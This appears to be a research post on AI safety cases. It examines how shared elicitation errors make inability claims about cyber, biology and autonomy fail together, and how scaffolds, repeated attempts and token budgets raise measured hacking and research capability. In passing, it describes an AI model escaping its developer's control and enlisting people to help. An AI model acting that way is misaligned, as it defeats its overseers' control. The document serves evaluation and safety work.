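A rare error that overturns most claims is much more likely to make all three fail than a common error that overturns few. We therefore can't calculate the chance that all three are wrong just from each claim's 5% chance of being wrong. The beta-factor model would put that chance at 4% in every column with a shared error, because in that model a common cause always makes the whole group fail.

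The bottom row shows how finding one false claim changes the probability that another is false. Suppose the shared error has a 10% chance of occurring and overturns 40% of claims when it does. If the developer discovers that its cyber claim was false, the probability of a shared error rises from 10% to 80%, and the probability that the biology claim is also false rises from 5% to 32%. If the cyber claim turns out to be true, the probability that the biology claim is false falls only from 5% to 3.6%.

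A failed claim is therefore a reason to re-examine the others, at least until someone finds out why it failed. If the cause was a broken grader in one cyber test, the failure gives much less reason to doubt the biology claim.

### Adding probabilities and multiplying them

A developer may want one number for the chance that at least one claim is false. Adding the probabilities that each of the three claims is false gives 15%. This is an upper bound however closely the claims are linked, because adding counts any joint failure more than once. Multiplying the chances that each claim is true gives an 85.7% chance that all three are true, but this assumes the claims are independent.

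In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a small part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber safety case, a seven-component argument that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. With either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the whole argument. When Barrett's team assumed lower values, such as 60% confidence that monitoring would catch every new attack within a day, multiplication gave 20% confidence overall and adding up the doubts gave zero.

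Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the addition method doesn't need it. They also point out that the claims in their fragment may depend on the same budget, team and research insights, so independence is doubtful even within one domain.

The upper bound also depends on getting the three individual probabilities right. A team might estimate its uncertainty by repeating a test 50 times and seeing how much the score varies. If all 50 runs use the same weak scaffold, the variation will show how much chance affected the score, but not how much the scaffold lowered it. Another 500 runs with that scaffold would make the team more certain of the score without correcting the error.

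In the worked example, teams that overlook the shared error would each report a 1.11% chance of failure. Those figures add up to 3.3%, but the correct sum is 15%. The true chance that at least one claim fails is 10.8%, so 3.3% isn't an upper bound on that chance. Multiplying the teams' figures gives a chance of about 0.00014% that all three claims fail, which is more than 4,000 times too low.

Barrett and colleagues mention a more sophisticated alternative, Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of one claim can depend on whether another is true. The worked example is a very small Bayesian network, with the shared error linked to all three claims. To draw the network, the developer would have to state its assumption about elicitation once, where reviewers from all three domains could see it. The developer would still have to assign a number to that assumption, and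 Barrett's team found such numbers hard to justify.

### Harms that need several capabilities

Some harms need only one capability. A model that can break into a hospital's computers and encrypt its records can do that harm without knowing any virology. For harms like this, the developer mainly needs to know the chance that any one claim is false. A shared error doesn't increase that chance if the probability given for each claim already accounts for it.

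Other harms need several capabilities together. For example, a model that tried to keep itself running outside its developer's control might need to break into servers and carry out a long project alone. If it does need both, it will fail as long as either the cyber or the autonomy inability claim is true.

In the worked example, two particular claims both fail in 1.6% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. A developer that treated the claims as independent safeguards would underestimate the chance of both failing by a factor of about six. For a harm that requires all three capabilities, the developer would underestimate the chance of all three claims failing by a factor of about 50.

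How much protection the second claim gives depends on who is trying to cause the harm. A human attacker might hire a hacker or use another company's model, and the plan could then go ahead even if the cyber claim is sound. A model acting alone has fewer ways to make up for a missing skill, though it might also persuade or pay someone to help.

Claims can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to elicitation. McDermid and colleagues describe the ability to speed up AI research as a potential common cause of other dangers. A model with that ability could help build a successor that is better at biology or hacking. The worked example leaves this out, so it may understate how closely the claims are linked.

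### Elicitation gaps and safety margins

In the worked example, a shared error overturns each claim only 40% of the time, partly because some claims have more room for error than others.

The elicitation gap in each domain can be divided into a shared part, *S*, and a part specific to that domain, *D*. A better general-purpose scaffold might contribute to *S*, while software for designing proteins would contribute to *D* in biology. If *M* is the safety margin in points, the claim fails when:

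*S* + *D* > *M*

Suppose the developer would give up its cyber or biology claim if the model scored 60 on the corresponding test. The model scores 45 in cyber and 35 in biology. A better scaffold then raises both scores by 20 points, to 65 and 55. Only the cyber claim fails, even though both original scores were too low by the same amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared gain is 0 points with probability 60%, 10 points with probability 30%, and 20 points with probability 10%. Each domain also has an independent 50% chance of gaining another 10 points. The cyber claim, with its margin of 15 points, then fails 25% of the time, and the biology claim, with its margin of 25 points, fails 5% of the time.

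The biology claim can fail only if the shared gain is 20 points, which is also enough to overturn the cyber claim. The two claims therefore fail together 5% of the time, four times the 1.25% expected if they failed independently. The cyber claim always fails when the biology claim does, but the biology claim survives in four out of five cases where the cyber claim fails. The failure of a claim with a wide margin is therefore stronger evidence that other claims fail too than the failure of a claim with a narrow one.

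The same improvement to the scaffold can raise real scores by different amounts, because 20 points on a virology quiz and 20 points on a set of hacking exercises may represent very different amounts of ability. It might add 20 points to the first and 3 to the second. Only experiments that apply the same methods in several domains can show how much of the gap is shared in practice.

A low score can also make a margin look wider than it is. Suppose a task has ten steps, and any mistake fails the attempt. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, which looks like near-total inability. If a better scaffold raises the per-step rate to 80%, the model completes the task about 11% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know both how far the score is from the limit and how quickly it rises with better elicitation.

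The conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues recommend need to cover both the part of the gap specific to each domain and the part shared across domains. If the cyber team considers only the tricks that hackers might invent and the biology team considers only new laboratory software, both margins could be too small because both leave out the shared part.

### Are separately acceptable risks acceptable together?

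Goemans and colleagues place their cyber argument within a larger safety case, which assumes that if each risk is acceptable on its own, the risks are also acceptable together. The risks they list include cyber, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They expect developers to support the assumption mainly with assessments by outside parties, including governments, and suggest that standard hazard analysis methods could help.

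Even without a shared error, a developer that would accept a 5% chance of failure in each of three domains might not accept the resulting 14.3% chance that at least one claim fails. If a shared error is possible and each domain's chance is still 5%, the chance of at least one failure is lower, but several claims are more likely to fail together.

The effect of a shared error on the expected damage depends on how the harms combine. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the expected damage is the same with or without the shared error. But simultaneous disasters could overwhelm the people who respond to them, making the combined damage disproportionately large. If two failures do twice as much damage as one, but three do 100 times as much, the expected damage in the worked example is 0.16 units when the claims are independent and 0.77 with the shared error, even though each domain's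 risk is 5% in both cases. One unit is the damage from a single failure.

Some harms need several capabilities and so don't belong to any one domain. The cyber team might dismiss such a harm because the biology team found that the model lacks the biological skill, while the biology team dismisses it because of the cyber team's result. Each team would then be relying on the other's claim as a backup, but the same scaffold could make both claims false.

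In their checklist for safety cases, Barrett and colleagues ask whether the assumptions in separate cases are compatible. That check could miss a shared elicitation error, because three teams that all assume adequate elicitation have compatible assumptions even if all three are wrong.

Fault tree analysis seems better suited to combined risks than failure modes and effects analysis, which is one of the methods Goemans and colleagues suggest. That method, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, starts with the known ways a component can fail and traces the effects upwards. Fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An analyst could start with a harm that needs both biological and cyber skills, list the claims that would have to be false, and then list the reasons each might be false. If "the scaffold was too weak" appeared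 under both claims, the analyst would know not to treat them as independent.

The template has no obvious place to record such a link, because it treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. Giving each of the three domains its own probability, such as 5%, would still not show a shared error unless the safety case also included which claims would fail together.

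## How much do better scaffolds and repeated attempts raise measured capability?

The gains in the worked example were invented, but several teams have measured real ones by giving the same model the same tasks in a different set-up. Some of the best-known before-and-after figures come from comparisons that changed the model as well, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the set-up.

A new set-up can raise a score by preventing failures where the model could have done the task but typed a command in the wrong format or stopped too early. It can also add tools, such as a debugger, or let the model try several times and count the best attempt. Similarly, a student might get a higher mark in a maths exam if the school corrects a misprint, allows calculators, or lets her resit and keep her best result.

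### Meta's hacking test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) tested whether language models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines, which the team at Meta had generated for the purpose. Each model read the source code and had to reply with an input meant to trigger the flaw, without giving any reasoning. The models did badly, and the team concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

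Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, repeated two of the test sets with a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger and submit answers for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt. The table gives the results on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model has to make a program print a score that is impossible in normal use.

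| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The often-repeated rise from 5% to 100% compares the same model, since GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. Most of the rise came from the tools and the room to reason, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on a single attempt with Naptime but only 0.20 with 20 attempts using Meta's prompt. The solutions behind that 0.20 were all partial and worth half a point each, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts.

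Repeated attempts mattered more in the other test set, where the model has to crash a program. The headline rise is from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. When Glazunov and Brand added software that detects crashes more consistently, its score with Meta's prompt rose to 0.32. With Naptime, it scored only 0.36 on one attempt but 0.76 on 20. Some programs also had an unintended, easy way to crash. With that removed, the score for 20 attempts fell to 0.55.

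Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's said that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with the same tools and 20 attempts. Much of its earlier failure therefore did not show a lack of ability, because it had not understood the task.

In its next version of the test, Meta acknowledged the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method, according to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025).

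Glazunov and Brand warn that real security research is much harder than these exercises, which always contain a flaw for the model to find. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that by October 2024 Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The approach can evidently work on real software, but one discovery doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

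### High-school hacking exercises

InterCode-CTF contains 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. In the original paper, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. EnIGMA, a more elaborate scaffold, solved 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2024) reported solving 81 of 85 with a fairly simple design.

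This series does not isolate the effect of better scaffolds, because the models and the tasks also changed. Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o to act and OpenAI's newer o1-preview to plan. Palisade also left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. If the agent had failed all 15, it would have scored 81%, which is 9 points ahead of EnIGMA instead of 23.

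Palisade's other runs do allow a comparison of scaffolds on the same model, GPT-4o. In the basic scaffold, GPT-4o could take ten actions per task and saw only its last five actions and up to 500 characters of each result. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks on one attempt and 43 within ten attempts. The improved scaffold had the model write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through. It also provided a longer history, more software and 30 turns. When GPT-4o also did the planning, it solved 79 tasks within five attempts, 36 more than in ten attempts with the basic scaffold.

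Palisade undid the changes in its best agent one at a time to see which mattered. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the old way of reading the model's commands, the largest drop from any change except using a smaller model. It solved four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and three fewer when Palisade removed either the planning step or the extra software. Differences that small could be chance, since the same agent sometimes solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. The four drops total 18 tasks, far fewer than the improved scaffold gained. The changes probably compensate for one another to some extent. For example, an agent with 30 turns has time to recover from a badly formatted command.

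Ten attempts raised GPT-4's score in the basic scaffold from 40 tasks to 53. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

GPT-4 solved 47% of the tasks on one attempt and 62% in ten attempts. If it had had a 47% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved more than 99% of them, so its chance must have been close to zero on many tasks, and more attempts help little with those. The better scaffold solved many tasks that repeated attempts had not, at least for GPT-4o.

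The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. They couldn't determine how much this affected the results, but they think the improvement is real. Remembered answers would help a model in either scaffold, although extra turns and attempts give it more chances to guess.

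### Failures that better software could fix

METR studied a model's failures to estimate how much a better scaffold would help it. It ran GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, on 77 tasks that included software engineering, hacking, machine learning and research. A simple scaffold let the model run commands and Python code and submit an answer. Trained reviewers then picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs.

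METR judged that 68 of the mistakes showed a real limit on what the model could do. Another 78 looked spurious, meaning that further training or a better scaffold could fix them without task-specific changes. The remaining six seemed to need fixes that might make the model worse at other tasks. The model sometimes gave up abruptly. For example, when asked to find the word behind a scrambled code, it ran one search, found nothing and submitted "fence".

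METR then tested its judgement on ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its own reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to the mistake, had the model generate new actions until one made sense, and let it continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model got stuck repeating itself, which software might also catch.

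If the same share of all 78 spurious failures had turned into successes, about 31 of the agent's 152 failed runs would have succeeded. That estimate is weak because it rests on ten runs with one kind of mistake, which METR chose from tasks where it expected spurious failures. A person also decided when the model should try again, though an automated check seems feasible, because the weaker GPT-4 Turbo spotted this mistake in all 20 cases that METR showed it. METR knew of no fix that would substantially improve performance with only a few hours of work.

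Later in 2024, METR had the same trouble with o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Neither exceeded the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had already improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the measured scores were lower bounds on what the models could do.

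### Several attempts at AI research

RE-Bench, also from METR, has seven research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it received, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution.

According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Anthropic scored the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.21 on four of these tasks, while METR had scored it at 0.51. The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. Changing the tester therefore seems to have affected the score about ten times as much as changing the model (0.30 versus 0.03).

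It is unclear how much of that difference comes from elicitation. Anthropic ran a modified version of the tasks and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects worse elicitation, but says he has not investigated how METR calculated its result. One of Anthropic's tasks had only four trials. METR's published scoring method picks the best of several runs, whereas Anthropic reported an average, so at least part of the gap may come from this difference in scoring.

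Changing only how attempts are counted can greatly raise a measured score. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a nearly identical average of 0.73 for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that Google used METR's scaffold on five of the seven tasks and gave the model a hypothetical budget of 32 hours per task, which it could spend on 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the shorter runs, Google carried out 64, drew many random samples of 43 from them, and based the result on the best score from each sample. On one task, the model can't see its score and so couldn't be expected to know which run was best, so Google used the average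 instead.

Both ways of counting are valid. The average describes what a user gets from one attempt, and the best run describes what a user can get from many. For an inability claim about AI research, the best run is usually more relevant, because a laboratory can try dozens of versions of a training program and keep the fastest.

Another of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much can depend on this choice. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file, and it passed 4 of 30 trials (13%), below Anthropic's threshold of 20%. But by the formula for repeated attempts, a user who ran the model ten times would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one program that passed. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that developers can easily improve a success rate of 10%.

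### Which gains would affect every domain?

Spurious failures are the most likely to recur across biology, cyber and autonomy tests. A model that tends to give up early or repeat itself will probably do so whether it is designing a DNA sequence or searching for a software flaw. METR used essentially the same scaffold for all 77 of its tasks, which covered several fields. Fixing that scaffold would mostly reduce the shared part of the elicitation gap, *S* in the previous section.

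Tools vary in how widely they help. A debugger helps a model find flaws in C programs but is useless for virology, so its effect counts as domain-specific. A Python interpreter or web access can help in almost any domain. Google excluded two RE-Bench tasks from its tests of Gemini 2.5 because they needed internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Some results can be checked immediately, such as whether a captured flag matches or a program crashes. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tests small models on InterCode-CTF in a setup where the environment checks each flag, and an agent that submits a wrong one can refine its approach and try again. A laboratory protocol can't be checked this quickly, because its user may not learn that a step was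 wrong until the experiment fails weeks later. Retrying is also riskier for a hacker on a real network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Developers also count attempts differently in different domains. Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if any one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10 to 50 attempts succeeded, but it averaged the biology multiple-choice tests over 100 runs. Averaging is reasonable for multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing at random would eventually pick the right answer to every question. Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5 to 30 attempts at hacking challenges but used an average on RE-Bench. A single-attempt score can thus understate a model's research ability without affecting the cyber result.

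### Has agent training narrowed the gap?

Most of these retests used models from 2023 and 2024, which developers had trained mainly to answer questions in a chat. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, which strengthens whatever behavior led to success. A model that formats its commands badly or stops too soon earns less reward, so this training should remove many of the failures that scaffolds used to fix. Prompts that tell the model to plan, check its work and read error messages should add less, because the model already does those things.

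Some later results fit this argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 InterCode-CTF tasks with what Google calls a simple harness, which prompted it to think about its plans and let it run commands and Python scripts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which counts each attempt in METR's run logs as a pass or a fail, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.45 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97.

But both comparisons change the model, and both include scores near the maximum. A scaffold can add at most 0.03 to a score of 0.97, so these tests would show little gain even if scaffolds still helped just as much with hard tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of the 13 harder Hack the Box challenges, which leaves plenty of room for a better scaffold to raise the score. Measuring the narrowing properly would require running an older model and a newer one on the same hard tasks, each with a plain scaffold and a good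 one.

Project Zero's Naptime scaffold helped the stronger of two models more. With 20 attempts, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score by 0.80 over Meta's prompt, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 0.02. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model needs a certain level of skill to use a complicated set of tools at all. A model trained as an agent should be better at using them, so it might gain more from a good debugger than its predecessors did.

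Agent training also can't make up for what the tester leaves out. It won't install missing software, restore internet access or turn an average into a best-of-43 score like Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 RE-Bench result. Software problems still occurred in the 16-hour biology exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2.

The argument is therefore convincing for spurious failures but much weaker for tools and repeated attempts. If it is right, agent training has mainly shrunk the part of the elicitation gap that all three domains share, so one weak scaffold would be less likely to invalidate all three inability claims. A developer would still need to check each domain for missing tools and decide how many attempts a real attacker, or the model itself, could make.

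## How much does more inference-time compute raise measured capability, and where does it stop helping?

An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that could not start it. Testers limit tokens to keep tests affordable and make models easier to compare. But a later user can buy more tokens, so a low limit can hide capability just as a bad scaffold can.

Until recently, a larger inference budget mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the results, because many agents soon lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), dates the change to around November 2025. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cyber tasks.

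### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

For the March tests, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. Each ran some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condensed earlier work during each run.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve roughly another 8% of AISI's tasks. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

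Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 30% of the tasks and each doubling adds 5 points. Reaching 50% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. An attacker who used 16 times as many tokens as the testers would therefore erase a safety margin of 20 points.

That may not be much money. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The amateur attacker in Goemans and colleagues' safety case has up to $1,000, enough for about 100 average runs, so that budget can't justify limiting tests to a few million tokens. Testing costs more than attacking because testers have to run many tasks several times each.

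Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small token budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who wants to save money would stop near the lowest cost per success, but a larger budget is needed to test whether the model can do the task at all.

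AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Most of these exercises test one or two skills, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a company's internal database. Another simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

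AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

Newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22 of 32. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

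Those limits lasted only a few months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested could finish the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would therefore have supported the false claim that no model could carry out the whole attack.

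The agents started with access to the simulated networks, which had no active defenders, so completing the range doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### The same method outside cybersecurity

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether larger budgets also help in other fields. In June, the team, based mainly at AISI, published results for six models on five benchmarks:

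- TerminalBench has tasks that the model carries out through a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro has realistic software engineering problems.
- FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many academic fields.
- HealthBench has medical conversations, which a grading model marks against criteria written by doctors.

McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's earlier results on hacking exercises and The Last Ones, which brought the totals to seven benchmarks and 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks.

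In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold. The team gave each run 5 to 30 million tokens and had the model summarise its earlier work when the text grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The team ran every task five times under each condition and counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct.

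The table shows how much scores rose when the budget increased from the typical published level (or the top of the range, where published budgets vary) to the new limit. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
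| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The average gain on TerminalBench, 1.3 points, looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add more points on TerminalBench than it did on Humanity's Last Exam. That rate is a rough estimate because the gains had a spread of 1.0 points, but all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

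The FrontierMath result is also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more. The gain varied greatly between models, and the newer models' training data may have included some of the public problems.

Readers of published scores often can't tell whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for these and similar benchmarks, including company announcements and leaderboards, and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

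### Did software scores rise by 1 point or by 25%?

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues had found much smaller gains on the same benchmarks, of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The July comparison starts at 1 million tokens, whereas the June comparison starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. At those larger budgets, the models had already made most of the gain.

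The figure that matters for an inability claim depends on how many tokens the developer allowed. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allowed the equivalent of about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. A developer at the bottom of that range could miss a large gain, while one at the top would miss very little, at least with this scaffold.

AISI recommends treating capability as a curve that shows the score at each inference-compute budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on capability.

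### Time horizons

Many claims about autonomy rely on the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

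AISI does the same with hacking exercises but focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

According to AISI's July post, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

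### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Long tasks usually need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The number rose with the time that a person would need, approximately as follows:

tokens needed = *a* × (human time)^*b*

Here *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1. If *b* is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens.

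Suppose a ten-minute task needs 500,000 tokens and a two-hour task needs 6 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, a capable model can finish the short task but will always fail the long one. The failure lowers the model's time horizon even though the model could have done the task with a higher limit.

The same pattern appeared in hacking and general software tasks, so one low limit could understate a model's capability in both. A developer that used this limit in all its tests might therefore make false inability claims about both cyber and autonomy.

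Tokens aren't the only obstacle, though. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, so if *b* is at most 1 and nothing else held the models back, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold. One model's horizon grew only sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, presumably because it lacked the skill or reliability to complete many longer tasks.

The 14-hour figure needs more caution. In May, the longest exercise in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer ones by July, 14 hours is longer than any exercise it tested. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their horizons.

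The 2-hour figure is also a little puzzling, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour and 14-hour figures seem to come from a trend fitted to several models, so they may not describe the strongest model well. The finding that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is much more secure than either figure.

### Newer models gain more

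A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that used the trend at 2.5 million tokens to predict when its cyber inability claim would expire would probably pick too late a date.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

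McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not on all six, and they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Newer models therefore benefit from large budgets mostly because they can keep working productively on harder problems.

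AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Where more tokens stop helping

All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. A model that writes a program can run it and fix any errors, but a model that gives medical advice in a conversation has no comparable test.

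McFadyen and colleagues are less sure what causes the plateau on HealthBench. Answering the questions might depend mainly on what the model already knows, the grader might fail to recognise better answers, or the scaffold might suit the task badly. HealthBench tests medical advice, so its plateau alone can't support a claim about biological weapons.

Even on HealthBench, extra compute can help if testers split it across several runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. They counted a HealthBench task as solved if its score exceeded 0.38, the median. The average share of tasks solved rose from 50% with one run to 78% with ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%.

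These figures assume that someone can pick out the best answer. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting only the first or last answer lowered the results. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Some models stop making progress before they run out of tokens. The scaffold ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. Raising the token limit would have done little for those runs unless something else made the model try a new idea. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens.

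A flat curve can also mean that a model has nearly finished the test. On The Last Ones, both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview stopped improving within the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they did not. All the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues used gave this feedback, so they can't show how much the models would have gained without it. Feedback is more realistic in cyber than in many other fields because a real hacker can often tell whether an attack has worked, though a real network won't confirm every success.

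The team also used just one scaffold, so a flat result shows only that extra tokens stopped helping when used in these ways. A different scaffold might still raise the score.

### Software projects that take weeks

The evidence on software is mixed. In March, AISI noted that METR's results suggested performance on some software tasks might stop rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues also cite a METR study of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex among work that found weak or no gains.

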